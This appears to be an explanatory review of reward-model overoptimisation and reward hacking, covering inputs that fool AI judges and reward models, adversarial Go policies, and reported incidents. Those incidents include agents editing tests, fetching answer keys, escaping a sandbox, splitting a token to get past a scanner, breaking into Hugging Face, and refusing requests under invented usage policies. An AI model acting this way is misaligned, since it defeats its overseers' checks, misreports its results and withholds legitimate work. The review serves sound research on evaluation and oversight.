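Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, which they found essential, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues also used a gold judge that reasons, and Raychev and colleagues used one that answers at once. In each study the more successful judges worked in the same way as the gold judge, so the true score may partly measure how closely a judge resembles the gold judge. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare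 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with the quick judge 42 times, which is too close to half to settle the question.

### The gold model is only a model

A gold model also only approximates human judgement, so its score can be wrong on optimised answers too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", the usual answer. With 100, it was a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

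The high true scores that Liu and colleagues recorded are a more serious case, because the gold score rose while the answers became useless. Their policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was right. This worked on both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where a small model of 8 billion parameters won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

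Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge could not produce their results, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could change the shape, so they examined the answers themselves, which had become more alike and more dependent on templates.

Studies that use human judgement as the true score provide stronger evidence. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against a reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

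*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on a proxy reward, using legal questions with checkable answers. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of 476, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. Meanwhile, the answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

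As a measure of quality, the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used falls between a single gold model and human graders. Each member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. The panel is therefore a reasonable stand-in for people on ordinary answers, but on optimised answers it could still make the same errors as the grader they were optimised against.

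The fall in quality is therefore real, not just a product of the gold-model design. The design lets researchers control the amount of selection precisely, but they cannot use it to measure how much worse people would find the answers, because a point on the gold model's scale has no fixed value to a person. The design also leaves out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it were grasping a ball.

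### What optimisation exaggerates

Length is the best-known bias that reward models learn. People tend to prefer longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how training turns this slight preference into a large one. Length is hard to correct for because longer answers often are better. Two methods of removing the bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Suppressing length can also push the policy towards other features that raise the score, particularly flattery and a confident tone.

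Real votes offer a way to test for this bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects cases in which the human voter chose the shorter of two answers, where the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favours answers only for their length and formatting would get all of these cases wrong.

Reward models also overrate some features that people don't particularly like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on answers altered to exaggerate one feature at a time. The mismatch was over 50 per cent for vague answers and for answers full of jargon. It was only about 15 per cent for answers with more structure, such as lists, since people liked those too. The comparison involved no optimisation, so it shows which biases a policy could exploit but not how far it would exploit them.

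Some exploited features are very specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. In one of the creative-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues, 94 per cent of the stories by the policy's best version began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly because it compared stories two at a time and could not detect the repetition.

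The appearance of careful reasoning can also raise a score. Wahi reports an automated search for better prompts in which one change raised the match between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had copied the wording of the reference explanations but was no more precise at finding defects.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36 per cent of them, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example one of two required points. In 35 per cent, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the rest, the answer was on a related topic or made a similar but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly identical. During training, the policy led the graders to make more mistakes of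 the same kinds, in almost the same proportions.

Researchers can study how a policy finds a bias by planting one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system that adds known biases to an AI judge and tracks when training begins to exploit them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases less related to the task. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy already writes occasionally, so a large error in the judge may go unexploited if ordinary answers never trigger it.

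## Deliberate search for inputs that fool AI evaluators

Training a policy against a reward model uncovers errors only as a by-product, and the policy usually stays close to ordinary answers. A tester can find out more directly how badly an evaluator can fail by choosing a kind of answer that is certainly worthless, such as a blank page or a string of meaningless words, and trying different versions to find one that the evaluator scores highly.

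A search that finds an input that fools the judge gives a lower limit on the judge's worst-case error. If a judge gives 9 points out of 10 to a blank page that deserves none, its worst-case error is at least 9 points, even if its average error is small. A failed search proves much less, since a better one might have succeeded. These tests avoid one weakness of the experiments with gold models, because people can tell that a blank page is a bad answer without a second model.

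### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that two leading reward models, one built on the open language model Llama and the other on Qwen, score some meaningless texts higher than answers by GPT-5. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker wrote an answer to a user's question, and a fixed table then replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with another, which destroyed the meaning. The reward model scored the garbled text, and training made the attacker more likely to write answers that scored well after the replacement. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

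The researchers tried two replacement tables, one that used the numbering of a different model's vocabulary and one that shuffled a single vocabulary at random. They tested each attack with eight answers to each of 100 new prompts. The results table shows the mean scores and how often a text beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beat GPT-5 |
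|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Attack with another vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The largest lead in the table is 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size predicts that people would prefer the gibberish in all but one of about 260 billion comparisons.

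Random tokens almost never beat GPT-5, so being unlike the training data is not enough to give an input a high score. The shuffled text also did badly against the Llama-based model before the attacker was trained, with a mean score of −18 and a success rate of about 1 per cent. High-scoring texts are rare even among meaningless ones, and finding them required a search.

The score also depended unexpectedly on length. In one attack on the Llama-based model, texts cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5, while the full texts of 2,048 tokens scored over 30. A tester who checked only the shorter extracts would have missed the error.

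Kwa and colleagues had run an automated search for high-scoring strings on two other reward models and found nothing comparable. The difference may come from the models or from the search, so their result is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

### Three levels of pressure on a grader of reasoning

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models for mathematics under increasing pressure. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the estimate after the last step is the total score. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, was trained to find the first mistake, and its total score is the lowest score of any step.

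In the mildest test, which involved no search, the researchers edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution or changing its length should barely affect its score, and these edits lowered the average by at most 0.04. Damage to the logic had uneven effects. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 on the Qwen model but by only 0.15 on the larger Skywork model. Deleting the question lowered it by 0.07 on Qwen and 0.20 on Skywork.

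The researchers then used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. To see whether the same tokens worked more widely, they added them to eight flawed solutions to new problems. The table shows the average scores before and after adding 100 tokens.

| Process reward model | Original problems: before | After | New problems: before | After |
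|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The search succeeded against the smallest model, had little effect on the larger Skywork model and lowered Qwen's scores. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its scoring rule, under which a gain on one step does not help if another step scores badly.

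Finally, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model on competition problems, with the process reward model's score as the reward and no deliberate search for the reward model's errors. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the mean score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had stopped solving problems and answered each one with the same sentence, saying that it would now solve the problem step by step, which got full marks because it contained no mistake.

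Qwen withstood the token search but failed completely under ordinary training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy being trained could leave the solution out.

The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its higher score came from style, the researchers reworded its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so rewording by itself probably does not explain the drop.

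Accuracy stayed flat partly because the policy was weak. It had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that the score can approach its maximum while the policy gets no better at mathematics, but a stronger policy might also have gained some real skill.

### Judges that pass empty answers

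Developers often use an AI judge to check a model's answer against a known correct one. Many judges accept answers with no content, even though the task seems easy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten such answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock phrases that introduce a solution. They submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five collections. The table shows how often each judge marked these answers correct, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers labelled by people.

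| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers passed: average | Highest rate for one answer on one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The larger Qwen judge was more accurate than the smaller one on ordinary answers but passed five times as many empty ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the larger judge's pass rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6 per cent to zero, which fits this explanation. On a collection of open-ended questions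 it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so there must be other causes.

GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest judges in the test, did better than the large open models, but their results varied widely between datasets. Claude passed 0.7 per cent of the empty answers on one general collection and 28.2 per cent on competition mathematics. GPT-o1 passed 0.4 per cent on competition mathematics and 17.6 per cent on grade-school problems. Both judges are now well over a year old, so these rates may not hold for the judges of late 2026.

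An answer can also interfere with the judge's instructions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which give the same answer to every request, and entered them in AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model.

Some tests submitted the same answer to every request. Answers containing self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the comparisons. An answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions confused the judge about what it was comparing and won 76.8 per cent. An automated search for a better opening raised that rate to 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified model on the benchmark. These figures include a correction for length that favours short answers, but even without it the improved answer won 76.9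 per cent. The search used requests from outside the benchmark, so the cheat did not depend on knowing the benchmark's questions.

### Go programs and encircled groups

The board game Go allows a cleaner test, because the rules determine who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning from any position, so it is an approximate model of the game's true outcome. A search uses these estimates to compare moves.

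The opponent learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows the opponent's win rate as KataGo searched more positions before each move.

| Positions searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
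| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer.

The opponent that beats KataGo is a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about a novice's level on a public server. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

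In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent starts by building a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The opponent then gradually encloses the ring from outside. For most of this time, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. By then it can no longer save the ring, and it usually loses the game.

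The ring shape seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The best moves and the safety of each group were the same in both, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like it have difficulty judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal games.

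KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it would rarely have encountered such groups in training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same kind of attack. This makes self-play a more likely cause of the weakness than the network's design. They also trained new opponents that beat repaired versions of KataGo.

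A longer search often finds the right move, but not always. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake after searching a million possibilities, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### Shared and private errors

If two evaluators make different errors, a developer can use one to check the other. Suppose each evaluator accepts 10 per cent of bad answers. Both will accept only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they make the same errors. In the second case, the developer needs different training data or another kind of check.

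The empty answers fooled judges from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families, so they exploit an error that these judges share. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against Qwen's process reward model, which grades differently, and that policy also ended up producing an empty introductory sentence.

The constant answer that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge exploited an error more specific to that judge. It won only 2.9 and 0.4 per cent with two Llama 3 judges. But when Zheng and colleagues ran a new search against each Llama judge, the win rates rose to about 95 per cent. A second judge with different errors therefore gives good protection only until someone searches against it too. Rewording the judge's instructions gave little protection. A search using four reworded versions of the smaller Llama judge's instructions produced an answer that won 92.1 per cent of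 comparisons under the official wording, which the search had not used.

A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo rarely beat other Go programs, but its strategy worked against them when a human used it. The trained program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, partly because it chose moves on the assumption that its rivals would reply as KataGo would. A Go expert on the research team then studied its games and applied the strategy by hand. The expert beat Leela Zero, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server, and won again after giving that version nine extra stones at the start. Other people have used the strategy against several more programs. A test that only replayed the original attack would have greatly underestimated how many programs share this weakness.

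The empty introduction and the ring of stones are both simple enough for a person to understand, and both transferred to many other evaluators, possibly because evaluators learn from similar data and so make similar mistakes. The gibberish study does not show whether exact token sequences also transfer, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each reward model.

### Whether ordinary training reaches these inputs

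Normal training is very unlikely to produce the gibberish. The attacker's answers became meaningless only because of the replacement table, and the researchers had turned off the KL penalty. Suppose a normal policy learned to always give the same meaningless text of 2,048 tokens, and the original policy would have given each token a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence would be about 14,000 nats, while useful training typically involves tens of nats or fewer. Training is also unlikely to produce the answer that confused GPT-4, since the researchers designed it using the judge's instructions.

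Empty introductions are much easier for the policy to reach, because many ordinary answers begin with one and the policy only has to stop there. If it originally did that once in 1,000 tries, doing it every time requires a KL divergence of only about 7 nats from the original policy.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident. While they were training a policy in the usual way, with a small KL penalty, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy then answered 94 per cent of 5,000 new questions with the same two-word introduction, and the judge marked about 90 per cent of its answers as correct. Tiwari and colleagues' training runs also exposed their models' errors without a deliberate attack.

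These cases show that ordinary training can find such errors, but not how often it does. Zhao and colleagues also report a run that did not collapse, and researchers have more reason to publish failures than uneventful runs. A developer would quickly notice a policy that answers every question with two words. The elaborate wrong solutions that Skywork rewarded are a greater practical risk, because someone has to check the mathematics to find the errors.

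An exploit that never appears in ordinary use can also become common once people know about it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before their work. After they published the exploit, people learned to beat the strongest Go programs without a computer's help. A company that wants its model to lead a public benchmark has a stronger motive to use such an exploit than a Go player does.

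## Reports from the training and testing of deployed models

Developers now train and test language models as *agents*, which can run code, edit files and often use the internet. A program usually checks whether the agent has completed its task. That program is an approximate model of whether the agent did what the user wanted.

A test suite runs software on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. If the suite tries three lists on a function meant to sort any list, a function that merely stores those three answers passes every test. A timing script measures the time between two moments, so a program that does its work before the clock starts appears very fast. An AI judge whose prompt lists what to look for can miss faults that aren't listed.

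People write test suites and timing scripts by hand, as they did the simulator that overrated checkerboards, so flaws in these tools need not come from gaps in training data. Unlike an airfoil, which cannot change the simulation that estimates its drag, a coding agent may be able to edit its tests or read the answers that the grader uses.

### METR's tests in 2025

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that models did both of these things, often successfully (CAISI, *Background*). That June, METR published the results of telling a model not to do them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the figures. The task was to speed up the training of a machine-learning model, and METR varied one part of the prompt.

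| Instruction in the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If so, the drop from 80 to 70 per cent is a difference of two attempts and could be chance. There is firmer evidence that the model gamed the score in most attempts, whichever prompt it was given.

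### The US standards agency's search for cheating

METR chose a task on which models were cheating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, instead searched the records of tests it had already run for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published the results in late 2025. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and what the task rewards. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded by cheating.

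| Benchmark | Intended task | How models cheated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system to find a secret string | Looked up the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in public software | Read a newer version with the bug already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in public software | Removed checks or added code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
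| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through one known weakness | Crashed the server another way | 4.8% |

In some CVE-Bench tasks, the grader checks only whether the server has stopped responding. CAISI reports that GPT-4o kept sending random data to a server until it went down, without using the vulnerability the task was meant to test. Several models found the same loopholes, as expected when the flaw is in the grader.

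The low rates partly reflect differences between models. All five cases of fitting code to the tests came from one of the five models, o4-mini, which did so on 1 per cent of its 498 tasks.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench string instead of finding it, some of them in most of their attempts, and none ever guessed correctly. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. A low rate of successful cheating can therefore mean that the grader is hard to fool, even if models often try.

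### Higher rates on harder tasks

Later reports give much higher figures. In June 2026 Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful fixes came from retrieving a known solution. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating.

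These figures are shares of successes, while CAISI's are shares of all attempts, and the difference matters most on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 2 per cent of its attempts at any task. If it also solves 80 per cent of easy tasks honestly, cheating accounts for about one success in 41. If it honestly solves only 5 per cent of hard tasks, cheating accounts for two successes in seven. Keeping only the passing solutions to a hard problem therefore selects for those that exploit errors in the grader, even if the model cheats no more often than on easy problems.

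Cheating can also make an evaluation useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

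### Where the goblins came from

Reward errors in commercial training can also have much milder effects. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. Staff compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

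The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, caused some of this. But as the mentions increased during training, they grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also trained later models on answers from earlier ones, which reinforced the pattern.

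OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too. Employees noticed the habit because "goblin" is an odd word. They might have taken much longer to notice a reward that slightly favoured something like confident answers.

### Finding a flaw by reasoning about the grader

Training reinforced the OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins because it earned a higher reward. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models worked out that goblins would score well. A coding agent can find a flaw more directly, by reading the tests and reasoning about what they don't check.

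Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training. In one passage, a model wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, so it could skip the real work and report success. The passage ended with "Let's hack." Rogero also cites a benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

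Some models also reason about tests they cannot see. In some runs of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

The n-fold limit on best-of-n selection offers little reassurance about such models, because it helps only when errors are rare before selection. In METR's 2025 test, the model gamed the score in 80 per cent of its attempts, even before any selection.

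Training can make this kind of reasoning more common. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of the training of o3, before any safety training. The researchers ran behavioural tests, which were not part of the training, on successive versions of the model. The share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It also speculated more and more in its reasoning about hidden tests and what they would reward. In one of the tests, such remarks became more frequent while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the change.

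The remarks were much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI sampled real traffic and confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01 per cent of its staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns.

A model can also cheat without writing anything about it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its cybersecurity tests, found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least sometimes. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. So although a written plan to fool the grader is good evidence that a model recognised the flaw it exploited, the lack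 of one doesn't show that the model found the flaw by accident.

### Flawed graders and broken instructions

A model can exploit a flawed grader without disobeying any instruction. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that its own prompts were partly to blame, because they did not forbid looking up Cybench answers or require attacks on CVE-Bench to use the specified weakness. CAISI still counted these cases as cheating, because a score that doesn't reflect the skill being tested is misleading whether or not the model knew the rules.

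The reverse can also happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an incident with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results publicly.

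The contest score reflected a real improvement, which was credited in a series of later record-setting entries. The model disobeyed an instruction, and the sandbox that should have enforced it failed to do so. OpenAI does not report whether the model recognised that it was disobeying. The two sets of instructions conflicted, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

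In a second case from the same report, the model deliberately evaded a scanner. It had found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's private records. The scanner blocked the attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole string never appeared in what the scanner checked. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The scanner was itself an approximate model of whether a command uses a password, and it failed on an input designed to evade it.

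In July 2026, OpenAI models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse to carry out cyberattacks for that test.

| Incident | Was the score or check flawed? | Did the model break an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin metaphors | Yes, the reward favoured certain words | No |
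| Crashed servers on CVE-Bench | Yes, any crash counted | No, the prompt lacked the rule |
| METR's 2025 task with "do not cheat" | Yes | Yes |
| NanoGPT upload | No, the improvement was real | Yes, but other instructions conflicted with it |
| Split token | Yes, the scanner missed disguised tokens | It knowingly evaded a security check |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, if stolen answers would have scored | It went far outside the test's scope |

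Repairing the grader would fix the first two cases. In the third, it would remove this opportunity to ignore an instruction, but the model would still be prone to do so when another flaw appeared.

### Missing denominators

OpenAI's July report gives no total for the tasks its long-running model attempted, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such incidents happen. The same limitation applies to METR's 44 incidents of agents exceeding their tasks or deceiving people. METR collected them for a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the companies could have withdrawn without public notice and could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central.

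Investigators can report only what they detect, so CAISI and AISI both treat their rates as minimums. CAISI had three AI models read each record and rate, from 1 to 10, how confident they were that it contained cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the center reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. People confirmed every case of successful cheating, which removes false alarms but cannot recover cases that the models missed.

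The cases that investigators miss probably differ from the ones they find. Suppose models cheat 200 times and announce it 100 times. If investigators catch 90 of the announced cases and 30 of the others, three quarters of the known cases were announced, compared with half of all cases. Reports can therefore make cheating look more open than it is.

Cheating can also go unnoticed for a long time. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator control of it. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed.

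Some studies of ordinary use do measure how often misconduct occurs. The research group Transluce examined records of people working with coding agents and found flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, such as false claims of success or weakened checks, in nearly 2 per cent of them. Tests give conflicting results on whether the problem is growing. In Rogero's survey, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. On another benchmark, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On a third, more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend.

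### Warning signs or fixable bugs

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees these incidents as early signs of a much larger danger. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

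Christiano argues that a model's training score is an imperfect proxy for how well it helps people, because a model can also score highly by working out what the grader rewards. Tests may not distinguish the two, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. If such a system became powerful enough to resist correction, people could not repair the grader and try again. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

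Evidence is mixed on whether gaming a grader leads to wider misconduct. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 during training and found no such behaviour. This result is only weak evidence against the link, because o3 had rarely succeeded in reward hacking during that part of its training.

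An engineer who spent decades testing computer chips and self-driving cars draws a more practical lesson. In The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), he treats the NanoGPT upload mainly as a failure of testing. OpenAI's published rules already covered the case: an explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks one found in the task's materials, and a model should ask before doing something irreversible. But OpenAI's public test suite had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first and none for the clause on instructions that arrive through a task. (OpenAI also has private tests.)

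He proposes listing the conditions that could matter, such as where an instruction came from, whether the action can be undone and how far into a task the conflict arises. Developers would then generate random tests for every combination, train the model on the combinations it handles badly and check the results on new cases. On this view, many of these failures are ordinary system failures that engineers can find and fix. He still calls the Hugging Face break-in misaligned behaviour and accepts that his method does not address a model that deliberately tries to defeat the tests.

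Christiano also expects repairs to work for a while, so the two disagree more about which failures matter most than about today's failures. The engineer's method depends on testers being able to see failures. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.) METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

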